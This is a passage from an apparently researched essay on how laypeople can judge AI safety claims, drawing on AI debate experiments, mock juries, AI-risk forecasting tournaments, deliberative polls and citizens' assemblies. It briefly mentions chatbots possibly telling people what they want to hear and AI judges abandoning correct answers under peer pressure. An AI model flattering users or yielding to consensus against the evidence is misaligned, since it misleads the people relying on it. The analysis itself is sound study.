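These figures also show how much consultancy's poor result depends on the coin toss. If the adviser is right in a share *p* of cases, listening helps on balance when 22 × *p* is greater than 24 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above about 52%. So if judges reacted to a company as they did to these advisers, they would gain from its reports overall as long as slightly more than half of its claims were true. But they would still be misled in many of the cases where the company was wrong, which public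 oversight most needs to catch.

Debate also led to better confidence ratings. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A judge who is 90% sure scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if right and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if wrong. Judges averaged 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, so judges who heard a lone adviser would have scored better by doing that. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, but the judges were clearly overconfident in both set-ups, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

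The lone adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and, if anything, made sceptical ones more accurate. After debates, the two groups were about equally accurate. When the lone adviser argued wrongly against a right answer, 60.9% of sceptical judges kept that answer, compared with 39.5% of mainstream judges. Stubbornness alone does not explain this, because 72.1% of sceptical judges gave up a wrong answer when the adviser was right, nearly as many as the 77.5% of mainstream judges. Perhaps people who often doubt official sources get more practice at weighing advice. But each group had only 34 judges, and the difference in how much the groups gained from hearing a debate instead of a lone adviser could be due to chance.

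If true and false claims are equally common, a 7 percentage point rise in accuracy corresponds to a gain of about 0.14 in discernment. That is more than most of the lessons achieved, but the comparison favors debate. The debaters supplied arguments and sources about the claim the judge was assessing, whereas a lesson has to help people judge claims its teacher has never seen.

### An adviser who is usually right

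Recchia and colleagues tested what happens when people know that the adviser is right most of the time. Each of 192 people answered four questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The adviser, GPT-3.5, had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Everyone could question it freely, and half first read arguments it had written for both answers.

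People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. So listening helped when the adviser was usually right, as the arithmetic above suggests it should. But anyone who had accepted the model's direct answer to every question would have been right 75% of the time.

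People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer overall, and were right more often when the model was wrong. This finding was exploratory and needs repeating, but it is the benefit one would want from a company's critic. Their Brier scores were worse, however, which conflicts with what Rahman and colleagues found, so reading two opposing arguments doesn't reliably help people judge how sure to be.

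Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. A journalist can question a company spokesperson like that, but someone reading a document can't. In a second experiment, people who checked a model's answers by searching online became more confident even in the wrong ones, which suggests that more searching may not be enough.

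### Newer advisers and groups of judges

The advisers in the experiments above were old models. Carro and colleagues used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms that scientists might build from mirror-image molecules). Each person judged one question, and about half began with a false general belief about the topic. In the debates, both advisers wrote at the same time, so neither had the advantage of going last.

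Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise overstates the benefit of debate because the judges started below 50%, so random guessing would have raised their accuracy by about 9 points. The final figures are a safer comparison, and they also differ by about 9 points. Chance could produce a gap of that size with roughly a hundred people per experiment, but this gap is close to the 10-point gap on the COVID-19 claims. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that two opposing advisers are better than one who is as likely to be wrong as right.

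Some of the benefit may carry over to related questions. In one experiment, Carro and colleagues showed people a debate on one question and then tested them on another about the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as for people tested on the question they had seen debated, but not clearly better than guessing.

Judges who were more confident after a debate were also more often right. Of all the judges who had seen a debate on their question, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Anyone combining several people's verdicts could therefore give more weight to the confident ones, a method called confidence-weighted voting. Suppose two judges choose "true" with confidence ratings of 30 and 40, and a third chooses "false" with a rating of 90. "True" wins a simple vote by two to one, but "false" wins a weighted vote by 90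 to 70.

Carro and colleagues combined the answers of people who had already judged debates, rather than running a separate voting experiment. The simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after them. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the second was the best result for human judges in the study. Individual judges were right 61% of the time after a debate, so most of the 19-point rise came from the debates. Weighting and counting their votes added about 4 points.

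The order matters because voting strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability 0.6, a majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.35. A vote among people who have heard only a misleading company report could therefore be less accurate than asking one of them. The gain from voting also depends on the judges making independent mistakes, and neighbours who watch the same news channel often make the same ones.

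Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy in human groups. In small groups with a neutral coordinator, 63.0% of people were right after reading the debate, and 62.2% were right after discussing it for up to ten minutes. When people instead talked with two AI models that argued opposite sides, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Discussion could lead AI judges to abandon right answers for wrong ones. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three or seven copies of one model, Claude Sonnet 4, and gave some copies true general beliefs and others false ones. In the three-judge panels, outnumbered judges gave in 25.8% of the time when they were right and 17.7% of the time when they were wrong. Requiring the panel to agree lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of different models with different personas, outnumbered judges instead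 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones.

Applying this directly to people would be a mistake, because the models' beliefs came from instructions and the models may have held on to some more firmly than others. But if human groups behave similarly, a panel of people with the same background would be a poor choice for judging safety claims, and requiring unanimity would make it worse.

### Mock juries and opposing expert witnesses

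Courts have asked laypeople to choose between human experts for much longer. In a mock-jury study, volunteers hear evidence from an invented or simplified trial and reach a verdict. Researchers can make one expert's evidence better than the other's, then check whether the verdict follows the better evidence.

In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) assigned 192 students to 32 juries of six. The case concerned a man who blamed his colon cancer on chemicals at work. One expert described a sound study of the chemicals' effects on rats, and the other described a poor one that had no control group, gave the rats the chemical in an unrealistic way and had not been peer-reviewed. The experts had similar credentials, fees and records of testifying, and the researchers varied which side had the better study.

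In every version, lawyers attacked both experts over their credentials, their pay and how often they testified for the same side. For half the juries, a lawyer also pointed out the flaws in the weaker study. After discussion, jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the stronger expert 5.1 out of 6 for credibility and the weaker one 3.5. The other jurors rated them 4.8 and 4.4. Salerno and colleagues also report that discussion improved verdicts more reliably when jurors knew about the flaws. But the simple averages rose by about the same amount in both groups, so the credibility ratings are clearer evidence.

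Still, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the better study supported. The others chose the wrong verdict or couldn't agree within half an hour. Yet 80% of what jurors said about the experts concerned the substance of their evidence, so they weren't considering only credentials. Arguments about credentials and pay even seemed to help when they came from jurors who already favoured the stronger expert, perhaps because they persuaded people whom the scientific points had not. With so few juries, that finding is tentative.

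The study suggests that laypeople benefit from a critic who names a particular flaw in plain language. A juror can remember and repeat "There was no control group." A critic of Anthropic's claim about 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak could point out just as plainly that most of the recorded attempts were on a different model.

An opposing expert can also simply cancel out the first expert's testimony. *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic evidence, describes an experiment by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett in which 1,716 people took part in a mock robbery trial. Some heard only a fingerprint expert, while others also heard a defence expert give one of three kinds of rebuttal. A rebuttal could neutralise the fingerprint evidence, and CSAFE thinks rebuttal may teach jurors about the limits of such evidence more reliably than cross-examination.

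A rebuttal that makes jurors doubt fingerprint evidence is useful if they think fingerprint experts never make mistakes, as much of the public apparently does. But good fingerprint evidence should still carry some weight, and a rebuttal that leads jurors to disregard good and bad evidence alike doesn't help them tell the two apart. In some mock trials, an opposing expert has made jurors more sceptical of all expert testimony without making them better at noticing poor methods. A company facing a damaging report might be content with that outcome, since it needs only enough doubt to prevent anyone from acting.

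### Experts who argued about AI risk for weeks

The questions in all these experiments had a right answer, or at least a better-supported one. Claims about the overall risk from AI have no known answer to check judgments against, and arguing about them may not bring even well-informed people closer to agreement.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The experts were more worried, especially about AI. Four months of discussion changed neither group's views much, although the organisers rewarded good arguments.

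In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. Its 2024 paper, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes how the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed. One group put the risk at 20% and the other at 0.12%. After weeks of argument, neither had changed its estimate substantially.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave more complicated answers. However, many of those scholars could test their disagreement by running a study together, which isn't possible for the question of whether AI will destroy humanity.

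A layperson following the argument about AI risk could not have judged it by waiting for one side to give in. Track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence, have not helped much either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025. The experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate on them. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate, that would have been only weak evidence about risks many decades away.

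Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard University about a book Soares had co-written. The attendees' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, and they became more confident. They had chosen to attend, and the study had no comparison group. More importantly, nobody knows whether 70% is closer to the truth than 50%. In the experiments with known answers, a lone adviser moved people about as far in the wrong direction as in the right one, so a change of opinion alone does not show that an audience has learned anything.

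### When only one side has the data

Real disputes between a company and its critics differ from the debates in these experiments. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both used two copies of one model, so neither side was better at arguing. A company can usually afford more researchers and better writers than an academic critic can, though it may have no such advantage over a government or a large rival. In the experiments, one side was also always right and the other wrong. In a real dispute, both sides may be partly wrong, and they may disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable.

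Every debate in the experiments also had an opponent, but most claims in a 300-page system card will never be challenged by one. Critics choose what to contest, so a claim they leave alone may be sound, but it could equally be one that nobody had the time or access to check. A reader might still take their silence as a sign that it is sound.

Access to evidence is probably the most important difference. Both COVID-19 debaters had sources to cite, and in the earlier experiments with a hidden text, both debaters could read the text, so each knew what the other had left out. A company's critic often has only the company's own account. An experiment that gave the evidence to just one of two advisers would be closer to the real situation, but none seems to have been published.

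An invented example shows how much a critic's access to test results could matter. A company has run ten safety tests on a model. If the model is safe, all ten results are good, and if it is unsafe, one of them is bad. The critic has a 90% chance of recognising the bad result if they see it, and never raises a false alarm. A layperson starts out 50% confident that the model is safe, then hears that the critic has found nothing wrong.

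| What the critic can examine | Chance of finding nothing if the model is unsafe | Layperson's belief that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| All ten results | 10% | 91% |
| Three results picked at random | 73% | 58% |
| Three good results picked by the company | 100% | 50% |

(With three random results, the critic has a 30% chance of seeing the bad one and a 90% chance of recognising it, so the chance of catching it is 27%.)

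In the last row, the critic's finding no fault is no evidence for the claim, however skilled and honest the critic is. A layperson who treated that critic as having full access would be 91% confident when 50% was justified. Laypeople need to know what a critic could see before they give any weight to a critic who found no fault.

A critic with poor access can still be useful when the flaw is visible in public documents. Someone who reads the whole system card can point out that a test used a different model, or that the summary leaves out an awkward result, and the mock-jury research suggests that laypeople can use such points. Debate should therefore help most with claims about public conduct and with summaries that misdescribe the underlying report, and least when only one side has read the decisive evidence.

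Both sides in a dispute may have read a document that the public has not. In the dispute over Fable 5, officials could have answered the security expert Katie Moussouris by citing particular passages of Amazon's report, but the public could not have checked what either side said about it.

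## Deliberative polls on AI

A deliberative poll combines several kinds of help that the experiments above tested separately. Participants read a briefing, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and then give their opinions in a survey. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what a representative group would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it properly. His Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has run more than 150 of these polls, including several recent ones about AI.

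### How a deliberative poll works

Each step addresses a weakness of ordinary opinion polls or public meetings:

1. The organisers recruit a random sample of the population. People who come to an open meeting usually care more about the subject than most, and sampling should keep them from dominating.
2. Participants complete a survey before they learn anything, so that the organisers can measure later changes.
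3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, because people who answer ordinary polls often know little about the subject. An advisory committee checks the briefing for bias and mistakes.
4. They discuss the proposals in groups of about ten, with a moderator to stop confident speakers from taking over. On Stanford's online platform the moderator is software, which manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people to talk and intervenes when someone is rude.
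5. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views. Participants can fill gaps in the briefing this way, and they don't have to rely on a single expert.
6. Participants complete the survey again. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, who write joint recommendations, they don't have to agree on anything, so there is less pressure to conform.
7. A control group completes both surveys but takes no part in the event. Any change in its answers must have another cause, such as the news or the experience of having answered the same questions before.

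The event's effect is the change among participants minus the change among controls. If correct answers rise from 40% to 50% among participants and from 40% to 44% among controls, the event accounts for 6 of the 10 percentage points.

Real polls fall short of this design, mostly in their sampling. In October 2023 the lab ran a poll on AI chatbots with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the polling firm YouGov first interviewed about 16,000 members of its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US. About a third were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to take part, and 1,545 did. They assigned another 1,502 people to the control groups, and 1,108 of those people completed the second survey.

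The participants were therefore willing to give up part of a weekend, while the controls only had to fill in another questionnaire. In Brazil, Spain and the US the two groups held similar opinions beforehand, which is reassuring, but in Germany they differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals. Everyone in both groups had also said they were interested, so the similarity doesn't show that either group resembled the public. Chang and colleagues consider the weighted results representative of each country, but weighting can't correct for an unusual interest in AI, and 60% of US participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot.

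### What participants learned

Participants in the 2023 poll answered five knowledge questions before and after the event. The table shows the percentage of US participants who answered correctly and the percentage-point change in the other three countries.

| Subject of the question | US before | US after | Germany | Spain | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using chatbots | 69.1% | 76.0% | +4.9 | +3.2 | +5.4 |
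| Challenges of using chatbots | 51.2% | 63.4% | +12.6 | +13.2 | +3.2 |
| How chatbots work | 29.5% | 37.3% | +5.5 | +6.3 | −1.7 |
| What "hallucinations" are | 34.0% | 49.6% | +20.5 | +16.4 | +7.4 |
| What data language models train on | 19.5% | 24.4% | +13.6 | +8.3 | +4.4 |

The average share of correct answers in the US rose from about 41% to 50%. This is a modest gain even for a test of memory, because the briefing contained everything participants needed to answer the questions. In every country, participants improved most on a question about the meaning of a word.

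Some of the gain in knowledge may not have come from the event. Chang and colleagues compare participants' opinions with those of the controls, but report knowledge scores only for participants. People can improve on a test just by taking it twice, or by looking up an answer they were unsure of. In the German trial of lateral reading, even the group that had no lesson did better the second time.

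The lab found a similar pattern in November 2025, when it ran another poll with Meta about AI glasses and other wearable devices. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that the share of the 319 US participants who could pick an accurate description of "frontier AI" rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what hallucinations are rose from 38% to 55%. Knowledge of how AI models learn rose less, from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what kind of data language models use barely changed, from 12% to 13%.

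The results from India were weaker. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), participants there also got better at defining frontier AI and hallucinations, but not measurably better at explaining how models learn or what data they use. After an event about AI wearables, 33% could pick the best description of them, compared with 35% before. The lab concludes that deliberation did more to clarify definitions than to correct misunderstandings of how AI works.

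These questions may test only whether people remember the briefing, but remembering it is a necessary start. Someone who doesn't know what a hallucination is can't follow an argument about how often a model hallucinates, and many people don't know the term. However, Chang and colleagues also found that gains on several questions went with a fall in "don't know" answers, which suggests that participants were filling gaps in their knowledge rather than giving up false beliefs. Mistakes such as the belief that programmers write a model's rules may therefore have survived the event.

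A better test would use material from outside the briefing. After reading how developers test a safeguard, participants could read a safety claim about a different model and say what they would want to know before believing it. Someone who asked which model the testers had attacked would have learned something useful for judging such claims, even if they had forgotten every definition.

It is also unclear how long the gains lasted, since Chang and colleagues report no survey after the second one. This matters much more for equipping people to judge the next claim they meet than for polling. A pollster aims to record opinions when people are best informed, and later forgetting doesn't affect that record.

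### How opinions changed

The 2023 participants considered proposals about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should be as humanlike as possible or use a person's past conversations to improve their answers. For these proposals, Chang and colleagues do compare participants with the control groups. The change in participants' opinions differed significantly from the change in the controls' on 11 of the 36 proposals in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the US. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two such results per country. So the event probably changed some opinions in Spain, but the evidence that it did so in the US is weak.

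The largest US effect was a 0.6-point fall, on a scale from 0 to 10, in support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user. Among Brazilians, support fell by 1.1 points. Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions are also informative, because participants kept them after hearing opposing arguments. That is reasonable, although an unchanged opinion could also mean that a participant hardly listened.

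Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues held a poll on using AI in three kinds of government decision: where to resettle refugees, how to help people on welfare into work, and whom to release on parole. Their main finding was that participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab. The poll had a control group, so it is better evidence than a survey showing that people who know more about AI also like it more.

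Participants became more supportive after learning facts, hearing arguments and talking to strangers. Any of these could have changed their minds, so the result doesn't establish that opposition to AI comes from ignorance. Whether they were right to become more supportive depends partly on how often the systems make mistakes compared with officials, and a change in support can't show whether participants judged that correctly. It also depends partly on how much it matters to have a person make the decision, which is a question with no correct answer.

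In October 2025 the lab held a deliberation on a Colorado law covering AI systems that help make decisions about people, for instance in hiring, health care and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants and 273 controls from across the US, and 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado. Groups this small can reveal only large effects. If about half of each group supported a proposal, final support among participants and controls would have to differ by roughly 9 percentage points nationally, and 18 in Colorado, to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Comparing each person's answers from before and after the deliberation can detect somewhat smaller changes.

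The Colorado poll also shows how quickly a considered opinion can go out of date. By July 2026 the state had narrowed the law. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), companies that use these systems no longer have to write a detailed risk management policy or complete a lengthy impact assessment, and existing discrimination laws replace a separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Participants had discussed the companies' legal responsibilities, some of which may no longer be in the law.

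In November 2025, 503 people in the US and India took part in a poll on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. This required participants to judge what risks were acceptable, but not whether any particular agent reliably asks for approval, which is the kind of claim a company would make and a critic might dispute.

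### Sponsors and briefings

Meta worked with the lab on the 2023 poll, for which it chose the four countries, and on the wearables poll. The poll on agents also involved Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI company Cohere. These companies have an interest in what the public concludes about their products. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the events as a way to add public feedback to the expert advice Meta gets, and a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using such input was "very real".

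Participants tend to leave deliberative polls with a better opinion of AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists ten national results from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, and in all ten, more people said after the event than before it that AI had a positive impact on their lives. The rise ranged from about 1 percentage point in South Africa to 12 in Turkey. In the US, the share rose from 38% to 47% in 2025. The lab gives no control figures for this question, so some of the change might have happened without the events. A briefing that was too favourable to AI could produce this pattern, but so could an accurate one if participants had started out too pessimistic.

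Some of the polls' results were bad publicity for the sponsor, which is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that sponsors buy flattering results. Meta sells AI glasses, but opposition to glasses that always process their surroundings and decide for themselves what to record rose from 55% to 73% among US participants. Only 36% agreed afterwards that AI glasses would help them do what they want in their daily lives. In the 2023 poll, the statement that gained the most agreement across the four countries was that chatbots replicate biases in their training data.

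Outsiders also check the briefings. For the poll on agents, the reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI. This review is a real safeguard, but it could be more independent. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the Collective Intelligence Project as an adviser to the group of companies. According to the lab, some of the reviewers also sat on the expert panels. If they missed an error in the briefing, they might not have noticed it when answering questions either.

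The wearables poll had a similar weakness. Before the event, 56.5% of US participants used a chatbot that could answer questions only from the briefing. The chatbot may have helped people who dislike reading long documents, but it could not provide information that the briefing left out.

In the US, 20% of participants agreed that the platform running the discussions sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, and in India 51% did. Some Indian participants may simply have agreed with most of the statements they saw, since more than 90% also agreed that the platform gave everyone a chance to take part. Or they may have counted a prompt to consider the other side as an attempt to influence them.

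A sponsor probably has more influence over the questions than over the answers. Participants in Meta's polls could say how glasses and chatbots should work and who should make the rules, but they were not asked whether Meta's own safety tests were good enough. Researchers could test the briefing for bias by randomly giving half the groups a version written by the company's critics and also approved by the advisory committee. If both halves ended up with similar opinions, the sponsor's briefing probably had not swayed them. This test would not address questions left off the agenda.

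### Deliberative polls as a standard for chatbots

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for distinguishing helpful influence by chatbots from manipulation on questions where people disagree about the right answer. Democrats and Republicans may never agree on which way a chatbot should move opinions about tax, but they might agree that a deliberative poll is a fair way to change people's minds. If a chatbot moves opinions in the same directions as a poll did, that is some reason to think its influence is benign, while movement in other directions should be investigated.

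Hewitt and colleagues give several reasons for trusting the polls. Talking to people who disagree doesn't obviously favour one party, and participants hear facts they would otherwise have missed. If participants change their minds, they do so mainly because of reasons they accept.

To test the standard, they took 65 proposals on twelve topics from four Stanford polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six topics came from the 2023 Meta poll, and the others covered tax, benefits, energy and voting. The researchers recruited 4,088 US adults and randomly assigned each a topic and one of six chatbots. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest talked to it about travel.

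Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations too. This held for both the Meta topics and the others, but conversations about travel had no such effect. About 44% of the people who discussed their topic said the chatbot had changed their views. The six chatbots had very similar effects, although people liked some much more than others.

The chatbot conversations, however, left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican about the same. In the original polls, that gap had shrunk by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this.

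The standard has some merit for questions about values. If nobody can say which opinion is correct, a fair procedure may be the best available guide, and a chatbot that consistently pushed people in the opposite direction from the polls would deserve suspicion. There is less reason to trust the polls on questions of fact, because nobody has shown that they move people towards true answers when the facts are disputed. Participants do learn some facts, but their knowledge gains on AI were small and mostly in vocabulary.

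If a briefing repeated Anthropic's claim about 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak but left out which model most of the testers had attacked, participants would probably leave more confident in the safeguards. A chatbot that repeated the claim would then do better by this standard than one that pointed out the omission, because it would move people in the same direction as the poll, even though the other chatbot gave better information.

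Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose what goes into a briefing and that a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll does. They advise against training chatbots to match the polls, and recommend looking into large differences between the two one at a time, especially differences that benefit the chatbot's maker.

Agreement with a poll could benefit the company too. One of the six chatbots was Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and for half the topics the chatbots were compared with a poll that Meta had helped to organise. The models may also have absorbed the lab's published results in training, which would make their agreement with the polls less impressive. In the US part of the Meta poll, participants' opinions changed little more than the controls' did, so a mismatch on any one proposal may just be noise. Such noise would tend to hide a link between the polls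 and the chatbots, so it can't explain the link that Hewitt and colleagues found, but it makes the polls an imprecise standard for examining a single claim.

### Whether any poll tested a disputed claim

None of these polls seems to have asked participants to decide whether a company's disputed technical claim was true. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) says that participants discussed decisions involving "difficult tradeoffs with no simple answers", which fairly describes nearly all the questions in these polls. Such questions suit a method that measures opinions, because a representative group can say what it prefers without anyone having to judge whether its answers are correct.

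The 2023 poll came closest to testing how laypeople judge contested claims. Participants said whether they agreed with several factual statements that experts dispute, such as the statement that greater use of chatbots will make students lose the ability to think critically. Agreement with that statement fell in all four countries, by 7 percentage points in Brazil and less than 1 in the US. Nobody knows yet whether the statement is true, so we can't tell whether this was an improvement. Participants moved most clearly towards a well-supported view on the statement about biases in training data, where agreement rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the US but only 3 or 4 in Brazil and Germany.

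Deliberative polls could be adapted to test how well laypeople judge safety claims. Like the trial of lessons outlined earlier, such a poll would need claims that later evidence had settled. Organisers should ask participants separately whether each claim was true and what should be done about it. Besides the usual controls, another group would read the briefing and watch the experts but not join the discussions. Carro and colleagues found that discussion added no measurable accuracy once people had read a debate. If the same were true here, organisers could leave out the discussions and reach many more people.

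An expert panel for a claim still in dispute would be harder to assemble. In the dispute over Fable 5, few people could have answered questions about Amazon's report, and the model was back before anyone could have run a poll with proper recruitment and a vetted briefing. A deliberative poll would be more practical for questions that come up in every such dispute, such as how severe a jailbreak has to be before a company should withdraw its model.

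## Citizens' assemblies and panels on AI

Members of a citizens' assembly write their own proposals, whereas participants in a deliberative poll answer the organisers' questions. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* defines an assembly as a broadly representative group, chosen by lottery, that spends significant time learning and deliberating and then makes joint recommendations. Some assemblies are called panels or juries. Assemblies usually last longer than deliberative polls, often several weekends, and some can call their own witnesses. Both features should help with a disputed claim, because people often need a few days to work out what they should have asked.

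### Four panels and the experts they heard

| Panel | Members | Length | Result | Reported evidence of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, England, 2023 | 11 or 12 | about four days | 7 recommendations | none in the last daily bulletin |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | three weekends | 9 key messages | attitudes before and after |
| EPFL assembly, French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | 40 | four days | 20 proposals | attitudes, in an exit survey |
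| Snohomish County assembly, US, 2026 | 29 or 40 | three weekends | 35 recommendations | members' own accounts |

The English panel came closest to addressing frontier AI safety, the dangers of the most advanced models. It met in November 2023, during the UK government's AI Safety Summit. HVM's *Bringing people together on a topic that affects us all* (2023) describes a plan for 12 people drawn by lot to follow the AI Fringe, a set of events held alongside the summit. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023) says they attended sessions on the future of work, listened to an expert panel and watched recordings of a closing session at the summit.

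*People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) names eleven panel members, who recommended a global governing body for AI that includes citizens, help for workers who need retraining, and a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which would stay confidential unless something went wrong. They were glad that the summit's declaration took safety seriously, but wanted to hear more about present harms, the power of technologists, and practical ways to deal with AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. The panel was judging the summit's agenda and did not try to settle whether anything said there was true. Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat for Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring citizen deliberation into international AI governance, and others have proposed an assembly on the pace of frontier AI.

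The Belgian government's panel was much larger. In *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union reports that members saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications and then questioned speakers from universities, business and government. The organisers deliberately left out how AI works because they considered the members' expertise "social and human, not technological". The members seem to have disagreed, since they said in one of their nine messages that people can't look at a system critically without knowing where its data comes from and how it is trained.

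Members filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. The questions were about attitudes to AI and politics, so the answers can't show whether members learned anything.

The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva and describes it in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Members spent the first day learning and the other three narrowing eight groups of issues to five and writing proposals. The main technical speaker, Marcel Salathé, works at the centre and was on the organising team. Two members of parliament and a speaker from the association CH++ also appeared.

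One proposal calls for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL among the possible recipients. Members may well have come up with this on their own. In a survey before the assembly, 57% of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But a group taught about AI by someone from another institution might have given different examples. Members said they viewed AI more favourably by the end, and the report mentions no test of their knowledge.

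The assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, discussed how the county government should use AI. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both put its size at 40 members, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) and Sanford (2026), in *Cascade PBS reporting prompts “Civic Assembly” in Snohomish County*, put it at 29. The voting figures fit 29 better. Recommendations needed 80% support to pass, and one that AI should not replace whole departments failed with 79%, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40. If all 29 members voted, one more vote would have passed it.

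Members heard from law and IT professors, leaders of AI companies, the reporter whose articles had prompted the assembly and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from anyone who worked for the county. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although several members wanted to question them and a councillor who backed the assembly had suggested sending some. The members therefore wrote rules for tools such as Cora, which suggests questions to emergency call operators, without hearing from the county staff who work with AI. An assembly with the power to call its own witnesses could have insisted on hearing from them. In July 2026 the county council recognised the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*).

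### Values, procedures and technical judgements

The panels' recommendations fall roughly into three groups. Value choices concern what society should aim for, fund or owe people, such as retraining for those who lose their jobs. Rules of procedure concern who decides, who checks and who has to be told. Technical judgements depend on what AI systems do or how well a technical measure works.

| Panel | Value choices | Rules of procedure | Technical judgements |
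|---|---|---|---|
| England (7 recommendations) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Belgium (9 key messages) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| EPFL (19 proposals) | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Snohomish (5 recommendations) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Total (40) | 23 | 15 | 2 |

(The EPFL report gives its total as 20 but sets out 19. The Snohomish row covers only the five successful recommendations that KNKX describes. They may not be typical of all 35, but the themes listed in Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, such as transparency, data protection, regular checks and pilot projects, suggest that many of the others were also about procedure.)

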